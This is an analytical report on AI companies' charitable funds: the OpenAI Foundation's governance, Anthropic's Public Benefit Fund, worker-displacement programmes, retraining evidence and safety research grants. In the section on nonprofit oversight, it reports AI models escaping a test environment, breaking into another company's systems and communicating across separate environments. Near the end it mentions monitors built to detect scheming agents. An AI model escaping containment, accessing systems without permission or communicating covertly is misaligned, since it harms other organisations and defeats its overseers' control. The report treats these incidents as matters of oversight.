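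Several directors have other ties to the company. Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. Vélez and Vince lead banks that buy OpenAI's products. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board judge whether a relationship compromises a director's independence.

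Many of the senior staff also came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs the AI resilience programme, and Anna Makanju, its former vice president of global impact, runs the programme for civil society. The director of operations was an early member of OpenAI. The head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, came from outside the company and had overseen more than $500 million in grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. As of September 2026, the Foundation had not appointed a chief executive. Former employees may be excellent grantmakers, but Zaremba is in charge of funding research into the dangers of products made by a company he co-founded.

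Foundations control other large companies too, including the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. But critics cited by the Chronicle of Philanthropy say the Novo Nordisk Foundation, unlike OpenAI's, has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters, a California news organisation, asked what would keep the OpenAI Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

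### Is nonprofit control the safeguard?

OpenAI replies to its critics that control matters more than grants. Taylor called the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". On this view, a charity that can stop the release of a dangerous model does more good than one that pays for the damage afterwards. OpenAI defends the shared directors as a way "to avoid fragmented governance", and people who sit on both boards know more about the technology than outsiders would. The company also treats its products as part of the charity's work, and it listed the business's milestones among the year's achievements in the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that tax forms do a poor job of capturing OpenAI's activities, and that whether its product serves humanity matters as much as how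 it uses its wealth.

Some evidence supports the company. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter said the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data, and he reported no pushback. Ordinary corporate boards rarely have a committee with that power.

Other evidence casts doubt on the nonprofit's oversight of the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In May, OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating across supposedly separate environments, but had not understood the significance. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the warning signs, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.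 Taylor, who testified in the same trial, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that "ensures safety", which is odd if the nonprofit's control is the safeguard.

The critics' main argument is that the power to appoint directors is useful to the public only if the people who hold it put the mission first. They say that if most of those people are loyal to the company, the Class N stock mainly protects the same directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The warrant adds an incentive to favour the company, and Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant's price target could bias the committee towards speed.

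Even if nonprofit control worked perfectly, it would address only prevention. A committee that might stop the next model does not compensate people who have already been harmed. The shared board also creates a conflict of interest over grants. For example, Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might avoid funding safety research that could expose costly flaws in OpenAI's models, and might favour job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

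In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their corporate budgets. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have contributed, the Foundation's grant saved OpenAI's shareholders that expense and gave workers nothing extra.

### Harm from AI or general philanthropy

The Foundation has not published a breakdown of the $1 billion, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of it will address harm from AI, though the programme descriptions give a rough idea. The life sciences programme is general philanthropy that covers Alzheimer's disease, public health data and neglected illnesses that kill many people. This work is worthwhile, but it addresses problems that AI did not cause.

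AI resilience is much closer to a remedy. Its first priorities are the effects of AI on children, defence against biological threats, and independent testing of models. But better detection of outbreaks would be worth paying for even if AI did not exist. The jobs programme addresses a harm that OpenAI expects its industry to cause, and the Foundation has separately promised $250 million to address economic disruption. Community grants are only partly a remedy, since teaching people to use AI helps them cope with it but also creates customers.

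If the Foundation divided the $1 billion equally among the four areas that Taylor named, and all the money for jobs and resilience counted as remedy, $500 million, or 0.3% of its assets at the end of 2025, would go to remedying harm from AI. The actual share could be higher or lower. By September 2026 the Foundation's website listed three priority programmes, and jobs was not one of them. Its recent announcements covered health data, weather-dependent work such as forecasting for small farmers, and voice technology, all of which spread the benefits of AI.

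The Foundation's legal mission permits this mix because "benefits all of humanity" covers both a cure and a redundancy payment. Everyone the Foundation helps is a grantee, so an injured ChatGPT user has no claim on its $167 billion and would have to sue the company.

### What selling shares would change

Almost all the Foundation's recorded wealth is in OpenAI shares and the warrant. To make grants on a larger scale, the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or receive dividends. Selling will become easier when OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, which its finance chief told employees would happen in 2027 or sooner. Raising $8.4 billion a year would mean selling about 1% of the company annually at its March 2026 valuation.

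The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint directors and control the board through its Class N stock, as Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), members of a coalition of critics, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The memorandum's 21-day notice rule also does not cover sales of ordinary shares. So the need to keep control is a weak excuse for slow spending.

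Selling shares would weaken that control slightly. Because the Foundation holds 26% of the votes, other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director. If its stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%. They still could not remove more than a third of the board in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

Selling shares would also reduce wrong-way risk, because an 80% fall in OpenAI's share price would cut the Foundation's $140 billion stake to $28 billion. But the Foundation would gain less if OpenAI keeps growing.

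The shared board complicates any sale of the Foundation's shares. Nine directors have duties to the company's investors, who may dislike seeing the Foundation sell. Once the company is listed, those directors will often know things the market does not, which limits when the Foundation can lawfully trade. A selling schedule fixed in advance would largely solve this timing problem, and publishing it would let outsiders see whether the Foundation was keeping to it.

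## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic controls its Public Benefit Fund, and for now its board decides who gets the money. At OpenAI, by contrast, the charity controls the company. Anthropic announced the fund on October 18, 2026, and described its terms in more detail in the prospectus for its share sale. The announcement and the prospectus don't quite match.

### $70 billion in shares

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares to the fund, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a comparison of the two documents by a website built with Anthropic's Claude. That was 5% of the company's "fully diluted" share total on June 30, which counts both existing shares and those people have a right to receive later. The contributed shares are Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote.

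On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share, which made the fund's holding worth $70.3 billion. Two days later the shares closed at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which raised the holding's value to $75.3 billion. In October, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) had valued the pledge at $100 billion, but that assumed Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion.

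The fund holds shares rather than cash. Anthropic created the shares and gave them to a wholly owned subsidiary, so its accounts do not treat them as outstanding. They help nobody until the fund sells them or gives them away. If the fund sold 10 million shares at $83 and gave the $830 million to a retraining charity, other shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of Anthropic, exactly as if the company had issued 10 million new shares and donated the proceeds. Anthropic could have done that without a fund. The fund adds a published number that outsiders can compare with what Anthropic eventually gives away.

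The fund could not sell its whole stake quickly at $83 a share, because the stake is nearly as large as the public offering, which came to about $81 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares. Anthropic also diluted the stake from 5% to about 4.6% by issuing roughly 1.4 billion new shares in the offering and in a private sale alongside it.

Zinner reported that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 30. That is almost the same as the fund's value at the offer price. The suppliers can sue if Anthropic doesn't pay, but no laid-off worker can sue for a share of the fund.

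### How the fund could grow

Anthropic's announcement allowed the board to add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The prospectus instead measures the rise by share price and sets the baseline at the offer price. This is a stricter test, because a company can become more valuable by selling new shares, as Anthropic did in November, without its share price rising.

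To reach a milestone, the shares must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. The average price over the ten days before the new issue must also be above the threshold. Trading began on November 19, so the first addition can't come before about April 2027. It would also require the price to rise 40% from its November 20 close.

| Milestone | Share price | Value of the fund's current shares | Value if the board adds the full 2% each time |
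|---|---|---|---|
| First | $124.50 | $105 billion | $151 billion |
| Second | $186.75 | $158 billion | $297 billion |
| Third | $280.13 | $237 billion | $552 billion |

These values assume that the fund spends nothing and that Anthropic issues no other shares after the listing. On those assumptions, the fund would own about 10% of the company after the third addition.

The last column depends entirely on the board, which "may, in its discretion" add up to 2% at each milestone. Anthropic presented the design as an alternative to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives. Those awards are normally contracts that require the company to give the executive the shares if the share price reaches the target. Anthropic would owe the fund nothing even if its share price stayed above $124.50 for a year. OpenAI's warrant is much harder to trigger, but it gives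 the OpenAI Foundation a right to shares.

### Did stockholders approve it?

Anthropic's announcement made the 5% share contribution "subject to stockholder approval". Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company still needed that approval. Anthropic's prospectus, dated October 26, used the words "we contributed" for the shares and stated no condition. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote in the prospectus and could not confirm that one had taken place.

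Stockholders may simply have approved the fund by written consent, which Delaware law generally allows in place of a meeting. A private company with a few large investors can collect the signatures in days. But Anthropic does not appear to have published a result. A recorded vote would help make the promise credible, since investors who had approved the fund would find it harder to complain later about its cost.

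The listing settled the baseline for the milestones but not how Anthropic will run the fund. In October the company promised to say more "in the coming months" about the fund's structure and governance. By early December it did not appear to have named anyone to run the fund, set a payout rate or announced a grant. Seven weeks is a short time to set up an institution of this size, so the delay is weak evidence of bad faith.

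### Why the fund is not a charity

Anthropic chose a wholly owned limited liability company, a form of business whose owners write most of its rules, instead of a tax-exempt charity. Anthropic said this would "give adjustability between different forms of giving", such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people.

The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. An American charity that gives money to individuals generally has to show that they are in need. An LLC could pay every translator who lost work to AI, including those with savings. It could also invest in a business that hires displaced workers, or support an organisation abroad without the checks that a private foundation has to make.

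But the LLC also avoids the rules that hold charities to their purpose. A state attorney general can act against a charity that misuses its assets, and a charity usually has to publish a yearly tax return. The 5% payout rule for private foundations would also require the fund to pay out $3.5 billion a year at the offer price. That would be an adequacy ratio of 0.23 for the $15 billion of lost income in the earlier example. The LLC has no minimum payout, so its guaranteed ratio is zero.

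Anthropic could have committed to spending the money while staying free to choose how. The LLC's founding agreement could require a payout of 5% a year, put independent managers in charge and forbid Anthropic from taking back the shares without their consent. It could also give an outside body the right to sue. None of this would prevent the fund from paying a translator directly. The need for flexibility therefore justifies choosing an LLC but doesn't explain why the board controls it.

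Until it approves a governance structure, the board "will determine the allocations and distributions", according to the prospectus. The shares "may be transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold". Anthropic has said publicly that it is dedicating the shares to the public good, but the prospectus allows a donation without requiring one. Token Runner noticed that the ban on using the shares for lobbying and political giving appears in the announcement but not in the prospectus.

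The fund is weak on the commitment test because it is, as Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it, "a new entity within the company". If the board cancelled the shares, every other shareholder would own a larger part of Anthropic, so the owners would gain about as much as the public lost. Anthropic's directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects, who would include displaced workers, but under Delaware law only stockholders, who would profit from a cancellation, can sue to enforce that duty.

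The fund is also a weaker reserve for accidents because it is inside the company. Selling shares early would reduce wrong-way risk, but the cash would still belong to an Anthropic subsidiary. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could claim whatever the subsidiary had left after paying its own debts. Injured people might be among those creditors, but they would have to share the money with others, including suppliers of computing power.

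### Timing

Anthropic may have had reasons besides publicity to announce the fund a month before the share sale. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on public offerings, told CNBC that the timing was mandatory in preparing for an offering and also "beneficial from an image perspective" (Liu, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*). Before they buy, investors need to know about a plan that could dilute them by 5%.

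Announcing early also makes the promise a little stronger. Everyone who bought at $83 could read about the fund first, so they have little ground to claim it took something from them. O'Keefe and colleagues made a similar argument for signing a windfall clause before the windfall looks likely.

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test of Anthropic's mission would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). The fund has cost Anthropic's shareholders very little so far, but that will change with the first large sale or gift of shares.

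### The older pledges behind "roughly 20%"

Anthropic also announced that "roughly 20% of Anthropic shares will be dedicated to the public good". The new fund accounts for only 5 percentage points of that. The other roughly 15%, worth about $210 billion at the offer price, comes from two older arrangements, and Anthropic has not published how much comes from each.

Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged when they started the company to give away 80% of their shares. They can choose the causes and the dates, and Anthropic has not described any way for an outsider to enforce the pledges. If they keep their word, the sums will be very large, but the money will be private philanthropy by people who became rich from AI, not a remedy from the company. Olson noted that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it will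 do the most good. Some of its supporters give heavily to animal welfare, which would not help displaced workers.

The second arrangement is a donation match. When employees pledge some of their shares to good causes, Anthropic adds more, and about half the staff take part. For early employees, it added three shares for every one pledged. Anthropic recorded $541 million of expenses for the match in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses. The match has the best record of any part of the 20%, but employees pick the causes, so it is not aimed at harm from AI either.

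Together, the three make Anthropic generous by the standards of large companies. But the total mixes money the company controls with money it doesn't, and none of it is set aside for people AI has harmed. Anthropic's $200 million programme on AI's economic effects is a separate commitment and more clearly a remedy, though it is worth less than 0.3% as much as the new fund.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

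Anthropic already has an independent body that could supervise the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and its purpose is to keep Anthropic faithful to its mission. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. One of those four seats requires an additional approval.

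The trustees are more independent than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation. They choose their fellow trustees by majority vote and only have to give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October: Clinton Health Access Initiative head Neil Buddy Shah, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, think-tank head Richard Fontaine and Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who may later want such a job have a reason to avoid annoying the company.

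Kahn also reported that the fund is separate from the Trust. The trustees do not own the fund's shares or decide who receives them. The Trust's stock carries no vote on general stockholder matters, so the trustees could not use it to approve or block the fund in an ordinary vote. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that the Trust can stop company decisions, but Anthropic has not said whether that includes decisions about the fund.

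The Trust has indirect influence because its trustees elect most of the board, which decides what happens to the money. If the board never approved a governance structure, or let the shares sit unused for ten years, the trustees could replace their four directors with people who would act. Those four would be a majority and could adopt a payout rule without votes from the founders' three directors.

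That power has limits. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through one special share, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Even an undisputed legal power can fail in practice. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Trustees are unlikely to risk a fight like that over a slow grants programme, and would probably do so only over a dangerous model.

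Anthropic could give the Trust a direct role by letting the trustees appoint the fund's managers. The fund would keep its flexibility, and the company would no longer choose who spends the money. The founders would lose little control of the business, because their 50.1% of the vote does not depend on how many shares the fund sells. The trustees would still owe nothing to any particular victim, and they would need staff, since four people with other jobs cannot assess $3.5 billion of grants a year.

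## Funds for workers displaced by AI

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could pay people who lose their jobs to AI, but the company has not promised to use it that way. Three smaller commitments from 2026 deal directly with job loss. The OpenAI Foundation promised an initial $250 million for "economic futures". Anthropic committed $200 million to research and $150 million to a fellowship programme. RAISE US, a nonprofit supported by AI companies and other large employers, has more than $735 million in commitments. Together these total about $1.3 billion, but displaced workers have no right to any of the money.

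### How many people have lost work to AI

Nobody has a reliable count of workers displaced by AI. Forecasts range from a few thousand jobs to half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers*, a New York Times report from June reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Layoffs across the American economy were very low at the time, and unemployment was 4.3%, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*.

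Three 2026 studies that looked for early signs of displacement seem to disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market explains at least part of the decline.

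The three studies measure different things, so they could all be right. None found mass layoffs. If AI is already doing harm, it is mostly to young people whom employers didn't hire, and they would be hard to reach with a remedy. A fund that pays people after a layoff would miss a graduate who never got a first job. She has no former employer, usually has no unemployment insurance, and can't show that she would have been hired without AI.

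Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* uses a model by Korinek and colleagues (2026) to describe possible economies in 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only when growth is faster than any in economic history. These are modeled scenarios from a company with an interest in the answer, but they show why a fund designed for today's losses could be far too small within a few years.

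### The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million

*Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, describes the three parts of the Foundation's plan but not how much money each will get. The first is better measurement of AI's effects on the economy. The second is support for workers and communities during the disruption, which might include help with job searches, easier access to unemployment insurance, and insurance against lower wages. The third is research on longer-term ideas such as public wealth funds.

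The money will go to outside organisations through grants, open calls and partnerships, so a displaced worker will get help only if one of those organisations offers it. The OpenAI Foundation picks these organisations, and most of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

The Foundation expected to announce its first initiatives by the end of 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have announced any grants from the $250 million. It has also contributed to RAISE US, which does not disclose individual donations. The Foundation moved faster with this year's People-First AI Fund, which helps community groups explore AI and is not meant for people who have lost their jobs. It planned to open applications on June 15 (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*), and by October 1 it had chosen 163 nonprofits to share $50 million (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*,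 2026).

### Anthropic's research fund and fellowships

Anthropic's $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund will pay for large trials of policies that might help workers. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out five areas, including retraining, income support and ways to give workers a financial stake in AI's growth. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund will probably support between 7 and 40 projects. Only universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply. Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million, because it found many small grants hard to manage. These rules exclude most local unions and worker centres unless they join a larger applicant.

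Some of this money could reach displaced workers as cash. Anthropic is willing to fund long-running trials of unconditional income at "livable levels", and trials that offer jobs to people who have lost theirs. But even if the whole $200 million were paid out at $30,000 per person, it would reach fewer than 6,700 people. A randomised trial also needs a control group, so many of the displaced workers who sign up would get nothing extra. Anthropic's public page for the fund, *Economic Futures*, lists research priorities but no grants.

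The $150 million fellowship, called Claude Corps, is much more concrete. Anthropic will pay 1,000 people $85,000 each, plus benefits, to spend a year helping nonprofits use Claude. Salaries account for $85 million, or 57% of the total. At least 400 host organisations will also receive $10,000 each, according to Gamboa, which adds about $4 million. The remaining $61 million or so has to cover benefits, training, mentors, evaluation and Claude credits. Credits cost Anthropic less to provide than customers pay for them, so the programme may cost the company less than $150 million.

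Anthropic leads the programme's strategy. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science, employs the fellows, and Social Finance, another nonprofit, evaluates the results. The first 100 fellows were due to start in October 2026. If they did, their salaries totalled about $1.4 million by the end of November.

Applicants must have less than two years of full-time work experience, so a translator with 15 years of experience cannot apply, even though Anthropic wrote when it launched the programme that AI companies have a responsibility "to invest directly in the workers absorbing the change". The age group is a sensible choice given the Stanford and French findings, but fellows don't have to show that AI has harmed them. A graduate with other job offers is as eligible as one with none.

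The fellowship also promotes Anthropic's product. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that sceptics see it as a distribution strategy presented as a public benefit. Fellows will spend a year building systems around Claude inside organisations that might otherwise have chosen a competitor or no AI at all. The nonprofits may still gain a lot, but $150 million of help with adopting AI is an odd way to remedy harm caused by its adoption.

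### RAISE US

Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was commerce secretary under President Biden, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US on June 25, 2026. It began with $500 million in commitments from backers that included Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, Amazon and Bank of America, and a goal of $1 billion over several years. By late October commitments had passed $735 million, after Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart joined (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*). RAISE US has not published how much cash it has received or spent.

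Most of the budget will pay for pilot programmes with state governments, overseen by about 15 staff and consultants. In Arkansas, RAISE US is backing a career guidance platform that uses AI. In Maryland, it will expand a paid "service year" for recent high school graduates and set up an accelerator for displaced workers who want to start businesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are funding RAISE US* (2026). Connecticut and Utah are the other two initial states. Wage insurance, which RAISE US also hopes to test, comes closest to compensation of any measure in the three commitments. It pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

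RAISE US is more independent of any one company than the other two programmes. Its donors compete with one another, and its board includes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American labour federation. It plans to judge its work by whether people "land and keep good jobs", according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). But several donors are also employers who might prefer subsidies for retraining to a duty to pay the people they lay off. IBM and Workday, both backers, have cited AI as a reason for job cuts.

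The group's policy lab, which will recommend ideas to governments, takes no corporate money. How much this protects the lab depends on what counts as corporate money. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a charity, and the Bezos family is not a company, but both owe their wealth to firms that sell AI.

| Programme | Who chooses the recipients | Payments known by early December 2026 | Main recipients |
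|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, $250 million | The Foundation's board and staff | None announced, apart from an undisclosed gift to RAISE US | Researchers and organisations that help workers |
| Anthropic research fund, $200 million | Anthropic | None announced | Universities, research institutes and large nonprofits |
| Claude Corps, $150 million | Anthropic and its nonprofit partners | About $1.4 million in salaries, if the first fellows started on time | 1,000 people early in their careers |
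| RAISE US, more than $735 million | RAISE US, with state governments | Not published | State pilots, training providers and some displaced workers |

### Whether a worker can claim anything

None of these programmes gives displaced workers an enforceable right to help. A worker can apply for a place in a pilot, but if the organisers reject her, she cannot appeal to a court or an arbitrator. Fellows have a right to wages under their employment contracts with CodePath, but those wages are payment for their work.

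If a wage insurance pilot promises a participant $400 a month for two years and she meets its conditions, she may be able to enforce that promise as a contract. But this right would last only as long as the pilot and cover only the people admitted to it. A state could create a lasting right by writing a successful pilot into law, and taxpayers would then usually have to pay for it.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme, gave workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition a legal right to seek support. Workers or their union could petition the Labor Department to certify that trade had caused the layoffs. Once it did, eligible workers could claim extended income support while they retrained. The programme stopped certifying new groups in 2022. Copying it for AI would be difficult, because an investigator can look up imports of steel or furniture but would find it much harder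 to determine which of a company's 300 layoffs were caused by a language model.

### What replacing lost pay would cost

If AI displaced 100,000 American workers who earned $60,000 a year, giving each of them half their pay for a year would cost $30,000 per person, or $3 billion in total. The three commitments add up to about $1.34 billion, and that figure may count some money twice because Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation also give to RAISE US.

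If the programmes stopped all their research, training and fellowships and paid every dollar to workers within a year, their adequacy ratio would be 0.45. Spreading the money over three years, which is closer to how multi-year commitments work, would lower the ratio to 0.15. At that pace the money would cover about 15,000 workers a year.

| Displaced workers | Cost of half pay for a year | Ratio if the programmes pay everything in one year | Ratio if they spread it over three years |
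|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.3 billion | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | $30 billion | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 9.7 million | $291 billion | 0.005 | 0.0015 |

The last row roughly corresponds to a rise in unemployment from 4.3% to 10% in a labour force of about 170 million. Anthropic (2026) uses 10% as the middle scenario in its Economic Policy Framework, a set of proposals for the US government.

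These ratios are generous because they assume all the money goes to workers. If a third of it did, the three-year ratio for 100,000 workers would be 0.05. But unemployment insurance would cover part of the loss for people who qualify. If it paid half their old wages for the first six months, a fund would need only $1.5 billion for the rest of the year, and each ratio would double.

Anthropic could afford much more than it has promised. If its Public Benefit Fund paid out 5% of its value at the offer price each year, the $3.5 billion would cover all 100,000 workers, but only about one in nine if a million lost their jobs.

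The funders could fairly reply that their programmes aren't meant to replace wages. The United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on higher education, training and unemployment insurance, according to the RAISE US launch statement. If a $20 million trial showed how to make even 1% of that spending work better, it would be worth far more than $20 million in cheques to workers. Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy research group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that running pilots with states and learning what works for different workers seemed like "a pretty good thing to do". But the benefit depends on governments adopting the results and on the results arriving in time. A trial that enrolls workers in 2027 and follows them for 30 months won't have results until about 2030.

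### What retraining has achieved

Much of the money will pay for services that the federal government has already tried. The evidence suggests these services work better than their reputation, but it gives little reason to think training can replace a lost career.

The National Job Training Partnership Act Study (Bloom et al., 1997) randomly assigned about 21,000 low-income applicants at 16 sites to a federal training programme or a control group. Over 30 months, the programme raised women's earnings by about 10% and men's by about 5%, or roughly $1,000 per person, but did not raise young people's earnings.

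A later trial, run by the research firm Mathematica in 28 local areas, separated the effect of training from that of other help. Some job seekers got only basic services, some also got career counselling and help with their search, and some could get money for training as well. Counselling and search help raised earnings. The offer of training money had no measurable further effect on earnings within 30 months, but people give up wages while they train, and the benefits might have come later.

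Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance are more relevant because its participants had lost established jobs. These studies reached opposite conclusions. Schochet and colleagues (2012) matched participants with similar unemployment insurance claimants in the same areas. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. But trade tends to eliminate whole local industries, so participants may have had worse prospects from the start.

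Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators more or less by chance, and some investigators approved more of them than others, so Hyman compared workers who drew a lenient investigator with those who drew a strict one. This is the more convincing of the two designs. Hyman found that assistance raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, but the yearly gains had disappeared by the end of the decade. That is a bad sign if AI makes new skills obsolete faster than trade did.

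Wage insurance has stronger evidence behind it than ordinary retraining. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, so Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) could compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after their 50th birthday. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years. The extra taxes they paid and the unemployment benefits they did not claim covered the cost of the insurance. Anthropic's framework cites this study but notes that Canadian and German trials were less encouraging.

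Training tied to particular employers and industries has also done well. Katz and colleagues (2020) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of a little over 10% to more than 30%. Many of these programmes are small and screen applicants carefully, so a version for a million people might do worse. Anthropic wants to test this with a "fire drill" that rapidly expands selected programmes for job seekers in one state. The test doesn't require an AI company's involvement, but it would be one of the more useful ways to spend the money.

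All these programmes depend on workers finding jobs that are safer from automation. Someone who retrains as a bookkeeper, for example, may be displaced again within a few years. A recent study of 23 million people in federal workforce programmes found that retraining rarely moved them into jobs less exposed to automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push*. Amazon spent more than $1 billion on retraining while speeding up automation in its warehouses.

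### Who should define the duty

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies doubts that companies can define their own obligations. She told Gamboa that she was also sceptical that any AI company would set aside enough of its profits for everyone affected. She wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job* questioned the independence of RAISE US because its backers gain the most from widespread AI adoption.

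This criticism applies more strongly to research grants than to cash payments. Both Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation want to pay for studies of how to tax AI companies' gains. Somebody should do those studies, but a company that selects the researchers can avoid people whose past work favours high taxes, and applicants know that. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting an outside panel choose the projects and promising to publish every result.

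Raimondo told Chalfant (2026), in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, that RAISE US was "not planning to wade into the national tax debate". Staying out of that debate may help the group work with governors of both parties, but it leaves out the policy that would cost its donors most. Raimondo also chairs a separate commission, funded by Google, that may be bolder. Harry Holzer, one of its members, said it would not hesitate to talk about resources and mentioned taxing excess profits.

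The funders' main defence is that Washington has done very little. Raimondo told Allen that federal action "isn't remotely keeping pace" with Americans' anxiety about AI. Congress has cut funding for its main workforce programme since 1973, and planned overhauls have failed. If the companies waited for the government to define their duty, workers might get nothing for years. Jane Oates, who ran federal employment programmes under President Obama, was more sceptical, pointing out that states as different as Texas and Massachusetts had already found ways to raise private money and train people for employers.

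The two sides agree more than they seem to. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes that "voluntary action isn’t a substitute for a government response", and the backers of RAISE US expect that expanding successful pilots nationwide will require federal action. Neither programme is therefore a reason for Congress to wait, but a legislator who wants to avoid a difficult vote could easily cite either as an excuse to delay.

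## Grants to safety researchers and newsrooms

AI companies also pay outsiders to look for dangers in their models. Most of these grants are far smaller than the funds for workers, and they don't go to people the companies have harmed. But a study that finds a flaw early can prevent harm that no fund could repair. The grants also carry a high risk of capture, because governments rely on many of the same researchers to judge whether models are safe.

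### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. That October they set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund had a little over $10 million.

At first the companies left the running of the AI Safety Fund to the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, which invited the first grantees in April 2024 to work on better ways of testing models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the results would be public, but the money could only pay for research on models that companies had already deployed. That rule excludes models that a company has built but not yet released, when a warning could still stop the release.

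For its competitive second round, the fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, who shared just over $5 million. One was Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against the people they work for. The announcement came about a year after the call for proposals, a long time in a field where companies replace their models every few months.

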